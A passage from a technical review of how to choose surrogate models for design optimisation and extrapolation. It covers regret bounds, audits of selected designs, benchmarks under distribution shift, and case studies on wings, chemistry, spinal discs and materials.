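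For $\sigma=1$ and $N=1{,}000$, the two bounds are about 2.0 and 5.3. When the designs are equally good, the exact average is 3.24, as in the table above. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the upper bound by only 1.4. With a well-behaved surrogate, a large pool is therefore not much riskier than a medium one. The upper bound doesn't apply to heavy-tailed errors, such as those of surrogates that exponentiate their predictions outside the convex hull.

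The examples with $R^2$ and squared error are worst-case constructions. They prove that neither number can guarantee a good choice, but they don't show how often a fitted surrogate behaves like this. What holds for every surrogate is a simple inequality, which Ma and Zhao take from earlier work. If $x^*$ is the best design, $\hat x$ the selected one, $f$ the true value and $\hat f$ the prediction, then

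$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\bigl[f(x^*)-\hat f(x^*)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)\bigr],$$

because $\hat f(\hat x)$ is at least as large as $\hat f(x^*)$. The regret is at most the underestimate at the best design plus the overestimate at the selected one. Errors on the other 9,998 designs have no effect on this bound, yet they make up almost all of an average error.

### Keeping the designs in the right order

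A surrogate with large errors can still identify the best design if it ranks the designs correctly. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the predictions are a strictly increasing function of the true values, both reach their maximum at the same design.

Ma and Zhao state this as an exact condition with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A surrogate's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible pool if and only if it scores one design above another whenever the first is better by more than $\varepsilon$. The condition is necessary because, if the surrogate gets such a pair wrong, a pool containing just those two designs produces regret above $\varepsilon$. It is sufficient because, if the best design in a pool were more than $\varepsilon$ better than the selected one, it would have scored higher and been selected instead.

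The condition is both necessary and sufficient only when the guarantee must cover every pool. For one known pool it is much stricter than necessary, because a surrogate can rank all the poor designs in the wrong order and still choose well if it ranks a good one first.

Low squared error does help with the ordering if it is low in the right places. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compare a random near-optimal design with a random worse one, and assume that their true values always differ by at least $\gamma$. To reverse such a pair, the surrogate must be wrong by at least $\gamma/2$ on one of them. It follows that

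$$P(\text{wrong order})\le\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\bigl(M_{\text{good}}+M_{\text{rest}}\bigr),$$

where $M_{\text{good}}$ and $M_{\text{rest}}$ are the mean squared errors in the two groups. With $\gamma=1$ and an error of 0.01 in each group, the probability is at most 8%. But if only 1% of the test designs are near-optimal, an overall error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1 among them, and the bound then says nothing.

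This agrees with the pool of 10,000, where the surrogate gets only one in 5,000 of these pairs wrong. The search still finds the faulty design every time because it looks at every design in the pool.

Tan and colleagues compared squared error with a ranking measure as criteria for choosing surrogates on design tasks. They trained five kinds of surrogate eight times each, ran a gradient search on every one, and recorded the true score of the best design the search found. They also tested each surrogate on high-scoring designs held out of the training data. The rank correlation between squared error on those designs and the recorded score was 0.23 on a robot-design task and −0.24 on a DNA-binding task. The ranking measure counts how many of the surrogate's top $k$ designs are truly in the top $k$ and averages over all values of $k$. Its correlations with the recorded score were 0.64 and 0.52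 on the same two tasks.

That is a clear improvement, and it led them to train surrogates on ranking losses instead of squared error. But with correlations of this size, an engineer would still often pick the wrong surrogate. The test also used high-scoring designs that an engineer trying to beat the best known design wouldn't have.

### Auditing the surrogate's choices

Ma and Zhao's alternative is to test the surrogate on the designs it selects. They count a design as bad if the surrogate overestimates it by more than a set tolerance. If a fraction $p$ of random designs is bad, a random pool of $N$ contains at least one bad design with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so for any surrogate the selected design is bad at most that often. With $p=1\%$ and $N=100$, the failure rate can range from zero, if bad designs never score highest, to 63%, if they always do. The engineer can't tell from $p$ alone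 where a surrogate falls in this range.

The audit measures the failure rate directly:

1. Draw a pool of $N$ designs in the same way as the real search will.
2. Let the surrogate select the design with the highest score.
3. Find the true value of that design by experiment or simulation.
4. Repeat with new pools, and count how often the selected design is bad.

About 300 rounds without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of selected designs are bad. When $N=100$, an engineer who tested random designs instead would need about 30,000 evaluations without a failure to show that $p$ is below the required level of about one in 10,000.

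Old data are a poor substitute for new evaluations. A set of 1,000 held-out runs makes only ten separate pools of 100. At one pool per round, an audit of 120 rounds would need 12,000 labelled runs, compared with 120 new evaluations. The surrogate's own predictions can't replace new evaluations either. If two designs are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate has them reversed, a procedure that counts predictions as measurements will certify the worse design without evaluating either one.

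A surrogate that rarely overestimates can still miss the best designs. To measure regret, Ma and Zhao evaluate two designs per round, the selected one and a fresh random one. They record how often the fresh design is better by more than $\varepsilon$, and prove that the probability of regret above $\varepsilon$ is at most $N$ times this rate. When regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, some design in the pool is better than the selected one by more than $\varepsilon$. If that design were set aside, the surrogate would still make the same selection from the other $N-1$, so the design set aside is like a fresh draw that beats the selection by more than $\varepsilon$. The factor of $N$ arises because any of the $N$ designs could be the one set aside.

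This certificate is very conservative. Even a perfect surrogate loses some of the comparisons, because a fresh design beats the best of $N-1$ others with probability $1/N$. With $\varepsilon=0$, multiplying this probability by $N$ gives a bound of 100%, although the surrogate's regret is always zero. A positive tolerance helps only when many designs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the best. On an artificial problem with several narrow peaks of similar height, the bound could not fall below about 73% even for a surrogate that returned the true values.

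The audit also requires many evaluations. With $N=100$, it takes at least 5,990 to show with 95% confidence that regret exceeds the tolerance at most 10% of the time. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can do much better in general, because a surrogate may give low scores to a small region that is excellent, and the auditor can find that region only by searching blindly.

They recommend a weaker certificate that most campaigns could obtain. The engineer runs 120 rounds with one evaluation each and takes the twelfth-lowest true value as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future selections will fall below it. The actual rate should be around 10%, because a tenth of the audited selections were at or below the floor. In 12 such audits, it was between 3% and 10%. The certificate applies to one fitted surrogate and one way of drawing designs, so it no longer holds if the engineer retrains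 the surrogate or changes the source of candidates.

### A test on 432 surrogates

To find out which measures predict regret, Ma and Zhao used three machine-learning problems in which they knew the true value of every candidate. Evaluating a candidate in these problems means training a model, and the candidates were 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model, 576 settings of a support-vector classifier and 15,625 small neural networks for recognising images. On each problem, they trained some surrogates on a random sample of candidates and others only on candidates from the worse half. Six types of surrogate, three training sizes and four random seeds gave 72 fits for each combination of problem and sampling method.

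The table shows the strength of the rank correlation between each measure and the surrogate's regret when it selects from 100 candidates. The audit measure is the rate at which a fresh candidate beats the selected one.

| Problem | Training candidates | Long audit | Audit of 120 rounds | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
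| Support-vector classifier | Random | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks | Random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural networks | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The audit did better than $R^2$ in every condition. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that this is partly by construction, because the audit repeats the procedure whose outcome it is meant to predict. It also used 240 true evaluations per surrogate, while the surrogates had only 40 to 400 training labels. An engineer with 240 evaluations to spare might do better to use some of them to improve the surrogate.

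Ma and Zhao calculated $R^2$ over the whole pool of candidates, so it used more information than any real held-out score could. It ranked the surrogates fairly well on gradient boosting and badly on neural networks, and an engineer could not have told from the $R^2$ values which case applied. Restricting the training data to the worse half changed the correlation for $R^2$ by no more than 0.05. In these tests, how well $R^2$ ranked the surrogates depended much more on the problem than on whether they had to extrapolate to better candidates. An engineer with data from only the worse half would have to calculate $R^2$ on that half, where it could easily rank the surrogates less well.

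Individual fits show why average measures miss the problem. Two ridge regressions, fitted to the support-vector problem by the same procedure, overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When they selected from pools of 1,000, the first never chose one of these overestimated candidates and the second always did. Random forests on the gradient-boosting problem made bad predictions for up to a third of candidates but almost never selected one of those candidates.

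For ridge regression, extrapolation explains most of the difference. In a follow-up with 60 ridge fits, Ma and Zhao measured how far each fit's highest prediction exceeded the largest value in its training data. This gap separated the dangerous fits from the safe ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous fit has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance level.) The check needs no new evaluations, so it is worth doing for any linear surrogate, although the evidence comes from one problem. It didn't work for gradient-boosted trees, where the AUC was 0.37.

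Audit results are also noisy. An audit of 120 rounds has a sampling error of about 0.03, so the surrogate with the best audit among many similar ones will probably look slightly better than it is. A second audit of that surrogate alone would remove this bias.

### Searches that leave the data behind

In those tests, the surrogates could only pick candidates from fixed lists. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied a freer search, over 38 design variables, for aircraft wings with a high lift-to-drag ratio. A neural-network surrogate predicts this ratio in about a second, while the full fluid-dynamics simulation averages about 30 processor-core hours. The simulation often returns no result for unusual shapes. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that had worked, and it often predicts a high ratio for wings on which the simulation fails.

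One method searched with the surrogate alone and then simulated its 32 best designs. At the lowest of three lift settings, none of its ten searches found a wing that the simulator could score. At the other two settings, four and five did. Using the simulation results to reorder the surrogate's list of designs didn't change these numbers. At the lowest setting, the list probably contained few workable wings or none. When the results also influenced which new designs the search proposed, the successes rose to six, ten and ten. At the two higher settings, the wings that the surrogate-only search found were as good as those from the search with feedback.

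Yang and colleagues also trained three classifiers to predict which wings would fail. Their AUC scores give a direct comparison of cross-validation with performance on designs that an optimiser proposed:

| Classifier | Five-fold cross-validation | Most extreme 15% of designs held out | Optimisers' designs, lowest lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
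| Nearest neighbours | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Holding out the extreme designs lowered the scores but did not change the classifiers' ranking. On the optimisers' designs, the classifier ranked last by cross-validation scored highest. This change matters little here because none of the three was much better than chance. At the other two lift settings, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. Part of the drop may be due to a conditional shift, since the classifiers learned from failures in an earlier dataset with different flight conditions.

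Another response is to make the surrogate's scores more cautious. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) describes how a surrogate with good average accuracy can still lead a search over supply networks to poor designs. Its method trains several neural networks and scores each design by a quantile of their predictions instead of the mean. A low quantile penalises designs for which the predictions differ widely, so the method can help only if the predictions differ most where they are least accurate.

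Ma and Zhao also tested a cautious surrogate of this general kind, a gradient-boosting model trained to predict a low quantile of the true value. On the support-vector problem, they audited two fits trained the same way, which overestimated 9.0% and 11.6% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. With pools of 100 candidates, the first fit never selected a bad one, while the second did so 30% of the time.

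## Controlled tests on engineering and simulation data

The theory shows that held-out error can select the wrong surrogate outside the design, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary engineering data. Researchers can test this by hiding part of a dataset, fitting surrogates to the rest, and checking whether the surrogates with the lowest held-out error also best predict the hidden part.

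Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, ran a broad test of this kind. They fitted 12 methods to seven public datasets, three of which come from simulators, one from towing-tank tests and three from physical measurements. For each dataset they chose a shift variable, such as the age of concrete, and tested the methods at three degrees of shift:

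- In distribution, they took the rows below a threshold of the shift variable and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing.
- Under soft shift, each row entered the training set with a probability that fell as the shift variable rose. A row one standard deviation below the average had an 82% chance, and a row one standard deviation above it had an 18% chance. The remaining rows formed the test set, so both sets covered the full range.
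- Under hard shift, they trained below the threshold and tested above it.

The table shows the hard shifts and how much they increased the median point error of the methods.

| Dataset | Training data | Hard-shift test data | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | 3.6-fold |
| Heating load of buildings (Energy) | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold |
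| Power-plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4-fold |
| Yacht resistance | Froude number (scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70-fold |
| Wear of a ship's gas turbine (Naval) | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | A second type added | 1.4-fold |
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2-fold |

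The first five involve extrapolation to inputs outside the training range. The engine and sensor datasets mainly involve conditional shifts, since their training and test inputs largely overlap. In every case the in-distribution error underestimated the error under hard shift, by amounts that varied enormously between datasets.

### Whether gains from tuning carry over

Lawal and colleagues tested whether the gains from tuning a method's settings on held-out data persist under a shift between training and test data. They tuned eight methods using only training data, as an engineer would have to before deployment. In each run they set aside a fifth of the training rows, fitted the method to the rest with its default settings and with several alternatives, and kept the settings that did best on the rows set aside. They then refitted the method with those settings to all the training rows and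 compared it with the default on the test data.

With seven datasets and five random seeds, this gave 280 comparisons at each degree of shift. The rank correlation in the table is between improvement on the validation rows and improvement on the test data.

| Test data | Rank correlation | Tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

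Under hard shift, a larger validation gain did not make the tuned model more likely to win, and it won about as often as it would have by chance. Under soft shift, validation worked as well as it did in distribution, even though Lawal and colleagues did not weight the validation rows by the density ratio. These results fit the theory that overlap between design and deployment determines whether held-out data are informative.

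The correlations are weak even without a shift, probably in part because some validation sets were very small. The yacht data had only 154 training rows, which leaves about 31 for validation. When several settings are compared on so few rows, the best one usually performs worse on new data than its validation score suggests (the optimizer's curse). The 280 comparisons also come from only seven datasets, so they are much less informative than 280 independent ones would be.

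These results are only indirect evidence about selection by point error, because the criterion was an interval score. Each method returned a 95% prediction interval, and its Winkler score, where lower is better, is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An interval of width 10 that contains the true value scores 10, while one of width 4 that misses it by 1 scores 44. A method can therefore improve its score by improving its error bars, even if its point predictions stay the same.

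The interval score is probably closer to point error under hard shift, where misses are common and the factor of 40 dominates. Across 77 pairs of method and dataset, the loss of coverage (the share of true values inside the intervals) had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the growth in point error. For one method, split conformal prediction, the researchers did use squared error to tune the underlying model, and the tuning made no statistically significant difference to the interval score at any degree of shift.

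### Whether the methods stay in the same order

The study also reports point errors, which allow a more direct check. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error as a percentage of the output's range, averaged over the seven datasets. It covers the 11 methods that always give an answer, and both columns use the same fitted models.

| Method | Kind of model | In distribution | Hard shift |
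|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 4.4 | 20.9 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 4.6 | 21.4 |
| Split conformal | Trees | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| NGBoost | Trees | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| LightGBM quantile | Trees | 5.0 | 19.0 |
| Quantile network | Neural network | 5.0 | 39.1 |
| Deep ensemble | Neural networks | 5.1 | 36.2 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | Trees | 5.2 | 19.0 |
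| Monte Carlo dropout | Neural network | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Quantile random forest | Trees | 5.4 | 18.6 |
| Bayesian neural network | Neural network | 6.1 | 30.3 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated here from the table's rounded averages, is about 0.2. Lawal and colleagues do not report this figure. The Gaussian process was the most accurate method in distribution but came sixth of 11 under hard shift. The quantile random forest rose from tenth to third, and the quantile network fell from a tie for fourth to last.

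Choosing the method with the lowest in-distribution error led to fairly modest regret. Its error under hard shift was 20.9% of the range, compared with 18.0% for the best method and an average of 24.0% for a method picked at random. The best and worst methods differed by only 1.7 percentage points before the shift but by 21 under hard shift, so the choice of method mattered far more there. In-distribution errors were a poor guide to that choice.

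Eleven methods are too few to estimate a rank correlation precisely. Even if the methods were independent, the observed correlation would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, and some of them are closely related. Averaging over datasets could also hide better or worse agreement within each one. The calculation is evidence that ranking methods by in-distribution error isn't reliable, but it doesn't show that such a ranking is worthless.

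Lawal and colleagues say that rankings "dissolve" under hard shift, but their statistical test doesn't show that a clear ranking existed and then disappeared. Under hard shift, six methods each had the best interval score on at least one of the seven datasets, and the test found no systematic difference between methods (p = 0.63). But it also found none on in-distribution data (p = 0.23) or under soft shift (p = 0.24), and it has little power with seven datasets. The tuning results are better evidence because they compare the same choices before and after the shift.

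### How trees, networks and Gaussian processes extrapolate

The Energy data show why models that fit the training data about equally well can differ so much outside that range. Heating load rises with a building's glazing area. Lawal and colleagues trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%. The figures below are averages over buildings, in kilowatt-hours per square metre, for one random seed.

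| | Load at 40% glazing | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 25.4 | |
| Deep ensemble | 24.5 | −0.9 |
| Tree methods (random forest and conformalised boosting) | 22.8 | −2.6 |
| Gaussian process | 21.9 | −3.5 |

A tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of thresholds and predicts one value for each group. All inputs beyond the last threshold are in one group, so the tree methods predicted the same load at 40% glazing as at 25%. The networks in the deep ensemble are built from piecewise linear functions, which continue in a straight line beyond the data, and here the trend did continue. The Gaussian process's predictions returned towards the average of its training outputs, so it predicted a lower load for more glass.

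On the Energy data, the tree-based methods' prediction intervals contained the true value at most 4% of the time under hard shift. Conformal methods widen their intervals based on errors on held-out training rows, but those rows come from the region where the trees were accurate.

Over all seven datasets, the deep ensemble's average hard-shift error was about twice that of the tree methods, so networks are not always the best choice for extrapolation. This is probably because a tree's predictions stay within the range of the training outputs, while a straight-line extrapolation has no limit. On the yacht data, though, resistance rises steeply above the training speeds, and none of the tree methods' intervals contained the true value. As in the theory, the best kind of extrapolation depends on how the output behaves outside the training range.

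Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's five networks tended to disagree more where their predictions were worse, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between interval width and error. But the ensemble's intervals were much too narrow and contained the true value only 60% of the time. An engineer could therefore use the disagreement to find the least trustworthy predictions, but not to set a safety margin.

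### A kernel chosen on the training data

For Gaussian processes, tuning meant choosing between the default smooth Gaussian kernel and two Matérn kernels, with $\nu$ of 3/2 and 5/2, which assume a rougher response. Validation selected a Matérn kernel in 28 of 35 runs. The effect on hard-shift coverage was large, and in opposite directions on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Coverage with default kernel | Coverage with selected kernel |
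|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Gaussian process | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Energy | Conformal Gaussian process | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Naval | Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Naval | Conformal Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.54 |

On the Naval data, the default Gaussian process reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the output's whole range, which are useless to an engineer, so the fall in coverage there is not entirely a loss. Even so, the interval score, which penalises width, was 419% worse for the conformal version on the Naval data and 60% better on the Energy data.

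Petit and colleagues found that standard criteria choose a good value of $\nu$ for predictions inside the design region. The choice also matters a great deal outside the region, where the training data don't show which value is right. For engineers who expect to extrapolate, Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or architectures instead of a single tuned one. They also recommend splitting the data along the variable that will change in deployment, which is related to leave-cluster-out validation.

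### A method that can decline to answer

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, mostly failed to give finite intervals under hard shift. Ordinary conformal prediction fits a model to 80% of the training rows and uses its errors on the other 20%, the calibration rows, to set the width of its intervals. The weighted version weights each calibration row by an estimated density ratio and also gives the new input a weight. A finite 95% interval exists only if the calibration rows hold at least 95% of the total weight. The new input's weight can therefore be at most one nineteenth of the calibration rows' combined weight, which requires at least 19 calibration rows even when all the weights are equal.

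When a new input is unlike the training data, its own weight is so large that the interval becomes infinite. On average, this happened for 98% of the test points in the five datasets with extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues regard this as the right response because the calibration rows carry no information about that region. The finite intervals weren't always reliable. On the concrete data, the method produced them for only 3% of the points, about eight per seed, and 67% of them contained the true value.

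The method also often gave no answer under soft shift, including for 76% of the points in the small yacht dataset. This happened because weighting leaves a small effective sample size, not because the density ratio was poorly estimated. On the six datasets where the exact ratio was known, the method gave no answer for 28% of points with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

Like weighted cross-validation, the conformal method has no evidence beyond the design, but it at least shows this limitation. Ranking models by held-out error nearly always picks out a best model, even when the data can't support that choice.

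### Shifts that the inputs don't reveal

The carbon monoxide sensor data show a failure that no check on the inputs would have caught. At most 1.6% of the winter test points fell outside the training range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded. For one seed, the Gaussian process's intervals contained at least 93% of the true values on held-out hours from before December, but only 69% to 74% in each month from December to March.

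The ranking of the methods also depended on the kind of shift. The two Gaussian process methods had the highest average coverage under hard shift but the lowest on the sensor data. Coverage doesn't measure point error, so these results are limited evidence of which method predicted best, but they suggest that a ranking from one kind of shift may not apply to another.

Held-out error can be too low even without any shift if related rows are on both sides of the split. The jet-engine data contain many rows per engine. When Lawal and colleagues assigned random rows to calibration instead of whole engines, the coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. In one band of remaining engine life, where coverage was near its worst, it fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals narrowed because a model predicts new rows from an engine in its training data more accurately than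 rows from a new engine.

### A spinal disc under heavier loads

In a test with a single simulator, the surrogate with the lowest held-out error was also the most accurate for most of the extrapolation. Atad, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Surrogate and Projected Gradient Descent*, built surrogates for a finite-element model of a disc in the lower spine, which calculates how far the disc rotates under a load, given 13 material parameters. They ran the model for 1,024 combinations of parameters at loads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newton-metres, then tested the four best surrogates on new combinations at loads from 0.5 to 10. The table gives $R^2$ (calculated like $Q^2$) averaged over four directions of loading.

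| Load (newton-metres) | Neural network | LightGBM | Gaussian process | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (trained) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Above 5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | −1.85 | 0.85 | −2.10 |

Above 5 newton-metres, every surrogate became less accurate but the network still ranked first, so an engineer who had selected it on the trained loads would also have had the best model at the higher loads. Its lead at the trained loads was large, with a mean absolute error of 0.10 degrees compared with 0.28 for LightGBM, the runner-up.

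The Gaussian process overtook LightGBM, a tree-based method, at the heavier loads, but it had already done so at loads between the trained ones, which required no extrapolation in load. A tree trained at whole-number loads predicts roughly the same value at 3.5 as at 3 or 4, because its predictions change in steps. Testing at the trained loads could not reveal this weakness, but an engineer could have found it by running the simulator at just a few intermediate loads.

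The best model also changed at 0.5 newton-metres, from the network to the Gaussian process. The very low $R^2$ values at this load make the predictions look worse than they are, because the disc barely moves and there is little variance to explain. Atad and colleagues consider this load unimportant because experiments rarely use it.

### Chemistry surrogates that predict later times

For simulations that evolve over time, extrapolation can mean predicting past the last time in the training data. *CODES* (Janssen, Sulzer and Buck, 2024) compared four surrogates for a system of 224 chemical reactions among 29 substances. One was an ordinary fully connected neural network. Another, MultiONet, is a neural operator, which learns a map from starting conditions to a whole solution. It processes the starting concentrations and the time in separate networks and multiplies their outputs. The other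 two compress the concentrations into a few numbers, predict how those numbers change over time, and convert the results back to concentrations.

On ordinary test data, MultiONet had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.0055, slightly ahead of the fully connected network at 0.0064. When Janssen and colleagues trained the surrogates only on early times, the fully connected network did best. It also did best when they removed times from the middle of the range, so extrapolation can't fully explain the change in ranking. MultiONet may have needed more of the time steps.

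The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. With 93 or fewer training samples, the two compressing models beat the others, although they had been the least accurate on the full dataset. This result comes from one dataset, and each model's settings had been optimised for the full version, which may have put some models at a disadvantage in the tests with fewer samples.

### Chemistry surrogates that use their own predictions

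In astrophysical simulations, a chemistry surrogate runs at every time step, starting from a state that its earlier predictions helped produce. Each surrogate therefore creates its own deployment distribution, as in a design search. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, tested the same four kinds of model with and without this feedback. They first predicted all 100 time points directly from the true starting state. They then divided the period into ten segments and started each later segment from the surrogate's prediction at the end of the one before.

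The table shows the mean error before and after this change on four simulated datasets. Errors are in powers of ten, so 0.3 means that a predicted concentration is wrong by a factor of two, and 1 means a factor of ten.

| Dataset | Fully connected | MultiONet | Latent polynomial | Latent neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial gas | 0.094 → 0.273 | 0.343 → 0.499 | 0.843 → 1.24 | 0.661 → 1.26 |
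| Primordial gas, varied surroundings | 0.259 → 0.719 | 0.613 → 0.667 | 0.743 → 1.60 | 0.693 → 1.58 |
| Gas cloud | 0.035 → 0.246 | 0.034 → 0.187 | 1.64 → 1.78 | 1.92 → 1.92 |
| Gas cloud, varied surroundings | 0.244 → 0.441 | 0.121 → 0.938 | 1.37 → 2.04 | 1.51 → 1.85 |

The best model under direct prediction no longer ranked first on the two datasets with varied surroundings (different levels of radiation and of heavier elements). This hardly mattered on the primordial gas, where the selected model was only 0.05 worse than the best. On the gas cloud, the regret was 0.50. An engineer would have selected MultiONet, whose predictions were then typically wrong by a factor of nearly nine, compared with less than three for the fully connected network.

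A large lead under direct prediction did not reliably show which model would stay ahead. In both reversals, the selected model's error under direct prediction had been less than half the runner-up's. Its 99th-percentile error was also smaller, so comparing the worst predictions would not have helped either. On the ordinary gas cloud, MultiONet had only a very slight lead but kept it.

The overall ranking of the models was much more consistent between the two sets of errors than the choice of best model was. The rank correlations, calculated from the rounded figures, are 1.0 for the ordinary gas cloud, 0.8 for each of the primordial datasets and 0.6 for the varied gas cloud. They are high mainly because the two latent models, which compress the concentrations, did worse than the other two in every case, so direct testing was enough to rule them out.

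Janssen and colleagues describe the latent models as more robust because their errors often grew less when the models ran on their own predictions. The latent neural ODE's error didn't grow at all on the ordinary gas cloud, but its median relative error was already 100% under direct prediction, so it had little accuracy to lose. Slow error growth is a poor reason to choose a surrogate whose error is large to begin with.

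This kind of ranking failure is comparatively easy to detect, because the repeated test needs no new simulations and only changes how the surrogate runs on the same held-out trajectories. The test is still a simplification, since in a full simulation the movement of the gas would also change the concentrations between steps. Janssen and colleagues suggest running small simulations with the accurate solver to find out which states the surrogate will have to handle, and training it on similar states.

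### Missing regions in topology optimisation

Giacomini and Huerta (2025), in *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, measured how error grows as the gap in the data widens. Topology optimisation finds where to put material to make a structure as stiff as possible for its weight. Their surrogate predicts the optimised layout from the position and angle of the load. They computed 2,700 layouts, one for each combination of 45 positions and 60 angles. They first compared several network designs on random splits. The best usable design had a relative squared error of about 12%, compared with 36% and 68% for two alternatives trained in stages.

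They then withheld a whole region of positions or angles in each of twelve further splits. The average error of the best network rose to 29%. The error was about 13%, close to the result for random splits, where training cases surrounded the withheld ones. It reached 42%, 44% and 60% in the three splits where the training data included no load position for a wide range of angles.

This experiment shows that errors grew, but not whether the ranking of the networks changed, because Giacomini and Huerta did not test the rejected networks on the withheld regions. They included an autoencoder as a reference, and it had a larger error than the surrogate in three of the twelve splits. But the autoencoder receives the true layout and only has to compress and reconstruct it, so it was not a candidate surrogate.

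The larger errors had surprisingly little effect in use, because the surrogate's layout is only a starting point for a conventional optimiser, which solves the physical equations and corrects mistakes. In five cases from the random splits, the surrogate's layouts had a compliance (a measure of how much a structure gives under load) 16% to 36% above the reference. In five cases from the withheld regions, compliance was 35% to 220% above the reference, but the optimiser brought it to within 4%. Starting from the surrogate's layout reduced the number of iterations by an average of 53% for the withheld regions and 54% for the random splits.

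## Retrospective studies: hold-out sets built to imitate extrapolation

Engineers who expect to extrapolate can withhold a whole region of their data instead of scattered runs, and choose the surrogate that predicts that region best. They then assume that the surrogate that extrapolates best to the withheld region will also extrapolate best to the region they care about.

The levelling-off curve from the theory of shift is a small test of this. The engineer had run the simulator at $x=0,1,2,3,4$, the target was $x=8$, and LOO error ranked three surrogates in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the engineer instead fits them to the runs at 0, 1 and 2 and tests them on the runs at 3 and 4.

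| Surrogate | LOO RMSE | RMSE on the two withheld runs | Absolute error at $x=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.58 | 1.61 | 8.9 |
| Straight line | 1.77 | 3.32 | 8.2 |
| Nearest run | 1.85 | 1.94 | 1.2 |

The nearest-run surrogate now correctly ranks above the straight line, and its error is only 20% larger than the quadratic's, down from three times as large. But the quadratic still ranks first, although it is the worst choice at the target. The quadratic has only begun to fall two steps beyond its data, and the engineer needs a prediction four steps beyond. To test the surrogates at that distance, the engineer would have to fit all of them to the single run at $x=0$.

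Most published studies have no equivalent of the last column. They compare scores from random folds with scores from withheld groups, and find larger errors on the withheld groups and sometimes a different ranking of the models. A different ranking isn't necessarily better, and to show that it is, researchers need further data from somewhere neither criterion has used. Few studies have such data.

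### Leaving out one cluster at a time

Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, warn that materials databases contain many variants of a few parent compounds. With random folds, nearly every withheld compound has a close relative in the training set, and a model can predict it by looking up the relative. A chemist searching for a new family of superconductors has no relatives to look up. Their alternative is leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation:

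1. Rescale the inputs so that they have comparable ranges.
2. Divide the materials into $k$ clusters with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each material to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats.
3. Withhold one cluster, fit the model to the others and predict the withheld one. Do this for every cluster.
4. Repeat for each $k$ from 2 to 10 and report the median score.

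They compared a random forest, a ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the value of the most similar training material. The scores are correlations between predicted and true values.

| Dataset | Folds | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Random | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Superconductors | Clusters | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
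| Thermoelectrics | Random | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Thermoelectrics | Clusters | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Steel fatigue strength | Random | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Steel fatigue strength | Clusters | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.41 |

Every score fell, most of all on steel, where all three models had scored almost perfectly with random folds. The ranking changed less, with the random forest first on all three datasets with random folds and on two of them with clusters. On the superconductors it scored below the nearest-neighbour rule, which cannot extrapolate at all. Its lead on steel is weak evidence because the scores there varied so much with $k$ (the standard deviation was 0.37 for the random forest).

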